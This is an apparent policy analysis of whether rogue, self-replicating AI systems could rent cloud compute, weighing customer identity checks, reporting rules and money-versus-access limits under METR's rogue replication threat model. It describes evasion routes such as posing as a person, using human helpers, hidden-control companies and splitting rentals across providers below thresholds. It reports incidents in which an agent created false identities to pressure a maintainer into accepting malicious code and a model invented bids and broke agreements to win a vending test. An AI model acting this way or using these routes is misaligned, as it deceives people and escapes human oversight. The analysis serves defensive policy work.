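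Anthropic published a related study in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, completed a simplified replication sequence across all eight test machines in four of five trials. It was too large for those machines, so it installed a much smaller model on them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's warning that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

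Customer checks can't stop a system that takes over machines instead of renting them, but cheap household devices are a poor substitute for a GPU node. In another of Anthropic's tests, 15 television boxes together ran a small model at 0.39 tokens per second, compared with 30 for each agent in the capacity estimates for GPU nodes. Running capable copies takes data-center hardware, so customer checks matter most if the system is better at buying access to that hardware than at breaking into it.

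### How four kinds of buyer would fare

An unauthorized buyer could be an AI posing as a person, a person knowingly acting for an AI, a company that has genuine documents but is secretly controlled by an AI, or a customer who splits purchases among many providers. The table shows what a provider might learn from each check.

| Check | AI posing as a person | Person acting for an AI | Company with hidden control | Customer spread over many providers |
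|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | That messages get an answer | How to reach a real person | How to reach a real business | Contact details for one account |
| Payment | Possibly that no bank can vouch for the payer | The helper's own bank or card details | The company's bank details | A fraction of the total spending |
| Identity | Possibly that the person doesn't exist | The helper's real name | The real name of the person who signs | The name on one account |
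| Ownership | Nothing, for a personal account | Nothing, for a personal account | The legal owners | The owners behind one account |
| Credit and purpose | Possibly a missing financial history | Possibly spending beyond the helper's means | Possibly a business that makes no sense | A plan that looks smaller than it is |
| Monitoring of use | Unpaid bills or attacks on others | Unpaid bills or attacks on others | Unpaid bills or attacks on others | A fraction of the activity |

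Identity checks work best against an AI posing as a person, because the provider can look for a record of that person at a bank, in a government register or with a company that has dealt with them before. Checks that only examine what the applicant submits are weaker, and AISI expected models to get better at passing them.

Some AI systems have already created false identities without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

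This incident shows that a current system may keep up a deception over many steps to finish a task. AISI found that several of the attempts came close to succeeding and failed only because people were vigilant. The incident doesn't show that the agent could have passed an identity check, since pressing someone to accept code is very different from proving your identity to a seller.

Agents in the same test also reused accounts that another agent had left behind. A provider that checks identity only at sign-up would miss this change of user, whether the account passed from one AI to another or from a person to an AI.

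A person who knowingly acts for an AI can pass an identity check with their real name, address and bank account. Their stated purpose, such as running an open-weight model for programming work, might also be true. A credit review could still flag the order if a student or a retired teacher suddenly wanted to rent ten nodes. The provider would also have a real person to contact, and perhaps to sue.

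Companies are harder to assess because a business can plausibly spend a lot on compute. If two founders let an AI system make all their company's decisions, the ownership records would stay the same and every document would be correct. The provider would see an ordinary software company with two human owners.

Even an institution that uses its own name can go unnoticed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* recounts that Shenzhen University, which has ties to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon Web Services. This became known only when Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. The article argues that mandatory customer checks would close this gap. That is plausible because a university's identity documents show where it is based, but they would not show whether an AI system was directing its work.

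A customer that split its rentals among many providers would look small to each of them. Renting nine nodes costs about $156,000 a month at $3 per H100-hour, a believable bill for a startup. Ten such accounts would have the 90 nodes needed to run a thousand copies of a large open-weight model. Each provider could check its own customer thoroughly without learning about the other nine accounts.

### What the existing rules would miss

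The US rule of November 2026 would do little to help catch any of these buyers. The customer records it requires cover links to the listed countries, according to the National Law Review, and don't have to show whether software operates an account. A Canadian company run by an AI system would therefore raise no concern under the rule if its owners and clients had no links to those countries.

The threshold is also too high to catch a company renting enough compute for a thousand copies. Twelve million TPP equals about 95 eight-GPU H100 nodes. The 90 nodes needed for a thousand copies total 11.4 million TPP, so even a Chinese company could rent them all from one foreign data center without reaching the threshold. At the more optimistic estimate of 57 copies per node, a company could run more than 5,000 copies below the threshold.

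Other schemes have gaps too. The 2024 US proposal leaves out American customers. The high threshold that Egan and Heim proposed might catch an unauthorized buyer training a successor, but not one running copies. China's real-name rule identifies only the person or company responsible for the account.

Lowering the November threshold would make the rule cover more unauthorized buyers, but suppliers would still check them for links to the listed countries, not for control by an AI.

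### Why imperfect checks could still help

An AI system acting alone would have the most trouble. If it couldn't pass identity checks, it would need suppliers that didn't require them, or a human helper. Either would narrow its choices and probably raise its costs. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind closed models, so a check that the best closed models had just learned to pass might work against open ones for roughly that much longer.

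Relying on people is risky for an AI system. A helper could report it, keep its money or demand a larger share, and the system could not sue. People also tend to inform on each other when they get into trouble, as suspected members of the Storm-2139 network began to do once Microsoft's lawsuit became public. A committed helper might never do so, but an operation that needs many helpers can't depend on all of them staying loyal.

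Even short delays would greatly slow a system that is trying to multiply. Suppose each node earned enough to pay for another every 30 days. One node would become about 4,600 in a year, if there were enough GPUs to rent and work to do. If each expansion also had to wait two weeks for a customer check, the number of nodes would double every 44 days and reach about 310 in a year. The delay would matter much less if approved accounts could expand without another check. There is no evidence that any AI system can earn money this fast.

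Customer records also make it easier to shut a system down later. In AISI's incident, the unauthorized activity ran from July 25 to July 28, but staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert that exposed it. AISI controlled the machines and knew which agents were running on them. A cloud provider can close an account just as quickly once it knows which one to close. If investigators find one copy of a stolen model, a verified name or company could lead them to the buyer's other accounts.

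Most of these benefits depend on somebody discovering the system in another way. A developer might notice that its weights are missing, a helper might come forward, or a victim might complain about fraud. Customer checks would then be a good way to find the people responsible, even if nothing seemed suspicious when the account was opened.

### Would sharing information between providers help?

Providers could tell each other when they close an account for using a false identity. Suppose a buyer rents equal amounts of compute from ten providers, and each has a 10% chance of discovering the deception. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will discover it. With sharing, one discovery could lead all ten to close the buyer's accounts, rather than removing only a tenth of its capacity.

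The real chance is probably below 65%, because a document that satisfies one provider is likely to satisfy the others too. Sharing also works only if the accounts have something in common, such as a name, an owner or a payment source. It would help most against a customer that uses the same company for every account and least against one that uses a different helper for each.

Banks have long shared some information about suspected fraud, but cloud providers have particular reasons for caution. They compete for the same customers, and a list of who rents how many GPUs from a provider would reveal a lot about its business to rivals. Providers could share only information about closed accounts and confirmed false identities. Even then, one provider's mistake could shut an honest startup out of the whole market, so customers would need a quick way to appeal.

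Providers would also have to share information across borders, because an arrangement among American providers would miss accounts in Europe or Asia. The buyer in the example might then keep half its nodes. Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation key to effective oversight through compute providers.

### Live verification

A provider could also require the account holder to appear on a video call or in person. This would make it harder for an AI to pose as a person and would confirm that a helper exists and knows about the account. But a helper could still attend the call and answer truthfully. Calls will become weaker evidence as synthetic video improves, while in-person meetings should remain reliable for longer.

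The cost would be reasonable for large customers. A half-hour call might take $30 of staff time, less than two hours' rent for one H100 node. Meeting in person costs far more and would be impractical for most customers in other countries. But renting a large cluster already involves weeks of negotiation, so a meeting would add little.

Live checks would be more useful if providers repeated them when an account grew sharply or its contact details changed. A second call could reveal that the original customer had lost control of the account or handed it to someone else. It would also remind anyone helping the AI that they are personally responsible, which might deter some from continuing.

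A check that works today may stop working. Providers could hire authorized testers to try their checks against new AI models every few months, much as AISI does with simulated services. They would then learn when to replace a check, which they might otherwise discover only after an incident.

### Reporting suspected AI control

A duty to report accounts that an AI system seems to control would address the problem most directly. It would also be the hardest to define, because many legitimate customers let software run their accounts. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data, so agents that pay their own cloud bills may soon be common.

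A requirement to report every automated account would therefore give investigators too many reports about honest companies. It would be better to base reports on specific evidence: a helper who says they take instructions from an AI system, an account holder who can't explain what their machines are doing, or a developer's warning that someone has stolen its model weights. Providers would also need an agency with the expertise to investigate, and legal protection when they report in good faith.

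A provider could start by asking each new customer whether software controls the account and which person can switch that software off. Most honest companies could answer in a minute. An AI system or its helper could lie, but a provider that later discovered the lie could close the account without proving that the system had done any harm.

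## Is access to compute a tighter limit than money?

The answer depends on the buyer. Money is usually the tighter limit for a small or medium-sized buyer with a willing human helper. Access is usually tighter for an AI system acting alone, anyone who wants a very large cluster, and most new customers in a shortage. METR's 2024 estimates, the best-known attempt to quantify both limits, imply that a rogue population of AI agents would run out of money first, unless its access to compute was about ten times worse than METR suggested.

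### The two limits

The amount of compute a buyer can run at once is the smaller of two numbers:

attainable scale = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (what sellers will supply to this buyer)

Renting one H100 for a year at $3 an hour costs about $26,000, so a buyer with $10 million a year can pay for 380. If sellers will supply only 80, access is the tighter limit, and the buyer needs another willing seller rather than more money. If sellers would supply 800, money is the tighter limit, and the buyer needs a larger budget or a lower price to rent more.

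The two limits are linked, because a buyer whom most sellers refuse may find one that accepts the order at a higher price. US export rules had this effect in China, where a B300 server cost more than four times as much as elsewhere in October 2026. At four times the normal price, $10 million would pay for 95 H100s instead of 380. Customer checks can therefore reduce how much compute a buyer gets even if they don't block any purchases.

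Price also depends on the size of the order. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the cost per chip as roughly constant for small purchases, at about $30,000 for an H100. Clusters of thousands of GPUs also need cooling, fast networks and specialized staff. Worldwide, the cost per chip rises steeply with total investment because chip production can't expand quickly. One buyer of 10,000 GPUs would hardly affect the world price but would still have to pay it.

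*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) calls access to cryptocurrency "virtually synonymous" with the ability to acquire resources, since an agent could use it to buy virtual machines and install copies of itself. This holds only while money is the main constraint. More cryptocurrency doesn't help if a seller also requires a verified name or has no GPUs left.

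An agent that already works inside an organization may face neither limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists access, including to cloud infrastructure, as a factor in the risk of losing control of an AI system. In a video about METR's research, Wiblin (2026) says David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a model could run itself without permission. Rein concluded that a model could get enough compute for about one copy of a frontier system, but that the company would probably catch it within days or at most weeks. The employer pays for that compute, so the agent's permissions set the limit.

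### METR's 2024 estimates

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considers how far AI agents outside human control could multiply. It estimated that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5% of business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to pay them. It also suggested that the agents might acquire about 1% of the world's AI compute without a legitimate business. METR's researchers disagreed on whether relatively weak agents would acquire as many as 10,000 H100 GPUs.

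At $3 an hour, renting 10,000 H100s costs about $263 million a year, which is within the range of the revenue estimate. But the 5% share is only an assumption, and at that share, "hundreds of millions" implies total losses of at least $4 billion a year. The FBI received reports of about $2.9 billion in losses to this kind of fraud in 2023. Five percent of that is $145 million, enough to rent about 5,500 H100s for a year. Reaching $4 billion would require including losses that victims did not report or that occurred outside the United States. Thieves also can't spend everything they steal, because banks recover some payments and money launderers take a share.

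Some thefts are larger: *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) notes that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, enough to rent 76,000 H100s for a year. But North Korea's hackers had state support. The report expects that AI agents might match a criminal group of ten experienced hackers by the end of the decade, and that they could finance themselves by stealing or mining cryptocurrency. It estimates that a group of that size would have a budget of up to $1 million per operation, enough to rent 38 H100s for a year. Theft is a more plausible source of money than mining, since mining on rented machines usually costs more than it earns.

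The access estimate depends on how much compute exists. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) similarly estimates that 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs shipped over four years, based on $472 billion of Nvidia's revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. But those figures imply 12 to 19 million, and the lower end is more likely because some of the revenue came from networking equipment. Renting one percent of Epoch's count, or 150,000 H100s, would cost $3.9 billion a year.

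The income METR estimates, $200 million to $500 million, would pay for 8,000 to 19,000 H100s, about a tenth of the number its access estimate allows. Money would therefore be a much tighter limit than access.

Several of the inputs have changed since METR made its estimates. The 2024 stock in this table is calculated by assuming that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold during 2025, the rate Li estimated for the year to mid-2026.

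| Input | Late 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, in H100 equivalents | About 6 million | More than 15 million in January |
| 1% of the stock | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Price per H100-hour | About $2 on a one-year contract | About $3 |
| H100s that $200–500 million a year would rent | 11,000–29,000 | 8,000–19,000 |
| Availability to new customers | Good and improving | Almost none in March, probably better in late November |

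More chips exist, so renting one percent of them takes more money, and each dollar also rents fewer chips. Both changes tend to make money the tighter limit. The shortage tends to make access the tighter limit, because renting one percent of the world's chips is less realistic when existing customers have already reserved nearly all of them.

The 1% estimate is also the hardest input to check. Smugglers probably moved about 3% of the world's AI compute to China by the end of 2025, so 1% is not absurd for an organized group of people with companies and bank accounts, but it looks optimistic for agents without a legitimate business. Decentralized networks, an obvious place for such agents to look, probably have only 5,000 to 20,000 usable data-center GPUs in total. If the agents could get only 0.1% of the world's compute, access would limit them to 15,000 H100s, which is about the same limit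 as money would impose.

### Could sellers cut off the supply?

METR's estimates followed an online argument about whether replication is a serious threat. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned that an AI able to pay for its own hardware and adapt to countermeasures might be impossible to remove. He gave a 60% chance that this would begin an irreversible loss of control.

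Critics replied that paying for compute is the step society can most easily block. They accepted that it is hard to stop AI systems from committing crimes for money, but a rogue population becomes easier to find the more it works and spends. Egan and Heim's case for customer checks supports this view for rented compute, because a provider can suspend an account once it knows which one to suspend.

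Defenders of the threat model answered that completely blocking access to compute would be very difficult. Large numbers of gaming cards and data-center GPUs already belong to owners whom no government tracks, and strict controls in one group of countries would leave sellers elsewhere. They expected rogue systems to be hard to eliminate, but not to get 5% of the world's GPUs or match a well-funded company.

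These two positions are partly compatible, because sellers and governments might be able to keep a rogue population small without being able to eliminate it. They could greatly lower the supply limit, but the last few nodes would be the hardest to find.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could enforce an international agreement on AI, reaches a similar conclusion. As the hardware threshold for a dangerous capability falls, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of new compute remains tractable, but detecting hidden compute does not. Under the proposed regime, governments would monitor each chip individually, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. The regime would leave out older and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security, and enforcement would cost more as the threshold fell, because more people could break the rules. No such regime exists,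 so the study shows what governments could achieve with a major effort, not how tight access is today.

### Would rogue systems fall behind anyway?

The same critics made a second argument, which applies even if sellers refuse nobody. To stay relevant, a rogue population would have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improve their systems, with far fewer chips (ten thousand H100s are less than 0.07% of the January stock) and while hiding from the authorities. They thought only a superintelligent system could do this. Among less capable systems, they worried more about the millions that companies deploy deliberately, some of them in sensitive work.

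*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that access to chips will always be decisive. In its model of AI progress, each additional unit of training compute improves performance by less than the one before, so the lead of the largest models over cheaper ones shrinks over time. If that is right, a system with 10,000 H100s could come close to the frontier in performance without ever matching its hardware. The paper's model describes where scaling may eventually lead and doesn't show that the gap is closing now. A small lead can also be decisive in direct competition, such as between an intruder and a bank's security software.

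Defenders also pointed out that AI companies might deliberately slow down, which could let rogue systems catch up. One of them guessed that having powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. The critics replied that a world able to coordinate a slowdown could also restrict the compute available to rogue systems. Neither side had evidence from an actual slowdown. The defenders seem right that restricting compute is harder than coordinating a slowdown, because a few large companies could agree to pause training much more easily than thousands of GPU sellers could agree on whom to serve.

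### One node, 750 H100s and 100,000 H100s

The tighter limit is easiest to identify for a buyer of a given size. In each of these cases, the buyer has exactly enough money to rent the hardware for a year at $3 per H100-hour, and a real person or company places the order.

Tunguz's *The GPU Revenue Ladder* reports that an index of B200 prices rose from $4.40 to $8.08 an hour within six months. In the tight market scenario, H100 prices rise by the same proportion, from $3 to about $5.50 an hour, so each budget covers only 55% of the hardware it would at $3.

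| Hardware wanted | Yearly budget | Binding limit in a loose market | Hardware the budget covers in a tight market | Binding limit in a tight market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node (8 H100s) | $210,000 | Money | 4 H100s | Access until a machine comes free, then money |
| 750 H100s | $19.7 million | Money | 409 H100s | Access |
| 100,000 H100s | $2.6 billion | Access | 55,000 H100s | Access |

Money is the tighter limit for a buyer who wants one node when supply is plentiful, because many sellers would supply more than the buyer can afford. The smallest useful purchase costs even less. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives a price of $1 to $2 an hour for a single GPU that can run a capable open model with 27 billion parameters, and $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s that can run one with 122 billion. In a shortage like that of March 2026, even buyers of one or two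 GPUs might find nothing available, but they need only one existing customer to give up a machine.

A buyer of 750 H100s, enough for about a thousand copies of a large open model, can combine orders from several providers. In a loose market, the buyer runs out of money before running out of willing sellers. In a tight market, the buyer needs many providers to have stock at the same time. The order requires 94 nodes, and in March 2026 many providers had none available.

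Access is a tighter limit than money for renting 100,000 H100s in either market, mainly because of credit. Providers usually sell clusters of this size on contracts of four or five years. At $3 per GPU-hour, a four-year contract would cost $10.5 billion, and a 25% prepayment would use up the buyer's entire first-year budget. The provider would then depend on an unknown company for the other $7.9 billion. A provider with spare capacity is more willing to talk to such a customer but still faces the same credit risk.

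If an AI system acting alone can't pass an identity check, sellers that require one won't rent to it, regardless of the market. Access could then be a tighter limit than money, even for a single node.

### When earnings pay for more compute

Copies that earn money can add to the budget. Segerie uses the example of a GPU that costs $1 an hour. If an AI can keep earning that much by itself, he expects something like exponential growth, followed by a plateau.

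Suppose a buyer pays for each month in advance and spends everything its copies earn on GPUs for the next month. The number of GPUs then changes as follows:

GPUs next month = GPUs this month × (earnings per GPU-hour ÷ cost per GPU-hour)

At a cost of $3, a buyer that starts with one node would grow like this:

| Earnings per H100-hour | Monthly change | Time to reach 750 H100s | Time to reach 10,000 H100s |
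|---|---|---|---|
| $2.70 | −10% | Never | Never |
| $3.30 | +10% | 4 years | 6 years |
| $4.50 | +50% | 11 months | 18 months |
| $6.00 | +100% | 7 months | 10 months |

If a GPU-hour earns more than it costs, the operation can keep reinvesting its profits in more compute until sellers will supply no more, and access then becomes the tighter limit. If a GPU-hour earns less than it costs, money is the tighter limit throughout, because the operation shrinks every month unless it gets money from outside. A large theft or a rich supporter could then pay for a lot of compute, but only until the money ran out.

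The break-even point looks low. A node costs $24 an hour, so each copy has to earn $2.18 an hour if the node runs 11 copies and $0.42 if it runs 57. Many people earn more than $2.18 an hour, and a copy that did their work reliably could too.

Competition makes the condition harder to meet. Anyone can legally rent GPUs and run the same open models. If copies earned much more than their rent, businesses would run more of them, which would lower the price of the work and raise the price of GPUs until little profit remained. To earn more than that, an unauthorized system would have to do work those businesses won't do, such as fraud, or run a model they don't have, such as a stolen frontier model.

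A shortage can also raise prices enough to stop an operation from growing, even if sellers are willing to serve it. A copy that earns $4.50 per GPU-hour is very profitable when the GPU costs $3 per hour but loses money when it costs $5.50.

Tests of whether AI agents can make money have had mixed results. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, but made nothing in any of four runs. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the later Opus 5 ended a simulated year of running vending machines against rival models with an average balance of $11,182, a record for the test. It invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with the other models and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

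The vending result shows that a newer model can pursue profit over a long series of decisions, and will cheat to do it. But simulated customers can't report cheating to the police or their bank, and $11,182 would rent one H100 node for less than three weeks. Neither test comes close to the hundreds of millions of dollars in METR's 2024 estimate.

The table also assumes that every additional GPU earns as much as the first. A population that grew from 100 copies to 10,000 would need a hundred times as many clients or victims. Earnings per GPU would probably fall as it used up the easiest opportunities, so growth could stop for lack of profitable work before the population had rented all the compute sellers would supply.

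### Skill, secrecy and time

Money and access to compute don't help a system that can't use the compute well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected this to change as models improved.

Wiblin says agents do very well when they can measure their progress and try again, and much worse at long, messy work that depends on judgment. The testing company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. Running a secret business across dozens of cloud accounts would require at least as much judgment and leave less room for mistakes.

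An agent's skill can also limit self-improvement. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of labor to make the training 1% faster. It then ran six agents at high cost to find their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than the agents for the same money.

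The result was between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant ones before their progress flattened. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. Most of the money was spent on experiments rather than on running the agents. METR considers its setup inefficient but doubts that a better one would have changed the result much.

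Renting an H100 node for about five days costs $3,000. On this task, an unauthorized system without human researchers would therefore have reached the limit of its skill long before it ran short of money or sellers. AI companies can combine the same kinds of agents with experienced staff, which supports the view that rogue systems would fall behind. The test covers only one small problem, and the two newest models METR tested clearly outperformed the older ones, so this limit may not last.

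Secrecy sets another ceiling, because a buyer may have to stay smaller than its money and its sellers would allow. The growth formula shows how much discovery matters. If providers close 10% of an operation's accounts at the start of each month, and it loses the rent it has paid in advance, a monthly growth of 10% becomes a decline of 1%. In general, an operation stops growing when the share of its accounts closed each month reaches:

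1 − (cost per GPU-hour ÷ earnings per GPU-hour)

That is 9% for an operation that earns $3.30 per GPU-hour, 33% for one that earns $4.50 and 50% for one that earns $6. Providers can stop an operation without finding all of its accounts, but the more profitable it is, the larger the share they have to find. Fraud may bring in more than honest work, but its victims complain, so the most profitable operations may also lose accounts faster.

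Time is a limit because everyone else's compute is growing. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a rogue population has to grow by about 8% a month just to keep its share. At a constant price of $3 per H100-hour, it would need to earn about $3.25 per H100-hour and spend all of it on compute. An operation that started with one node and earned $3.30 would take six years to reach 10,000 H100s. By then the world's stock would be more than 300 times larger, so the operation's share would still be tiny, only three or four times what it was at the start.
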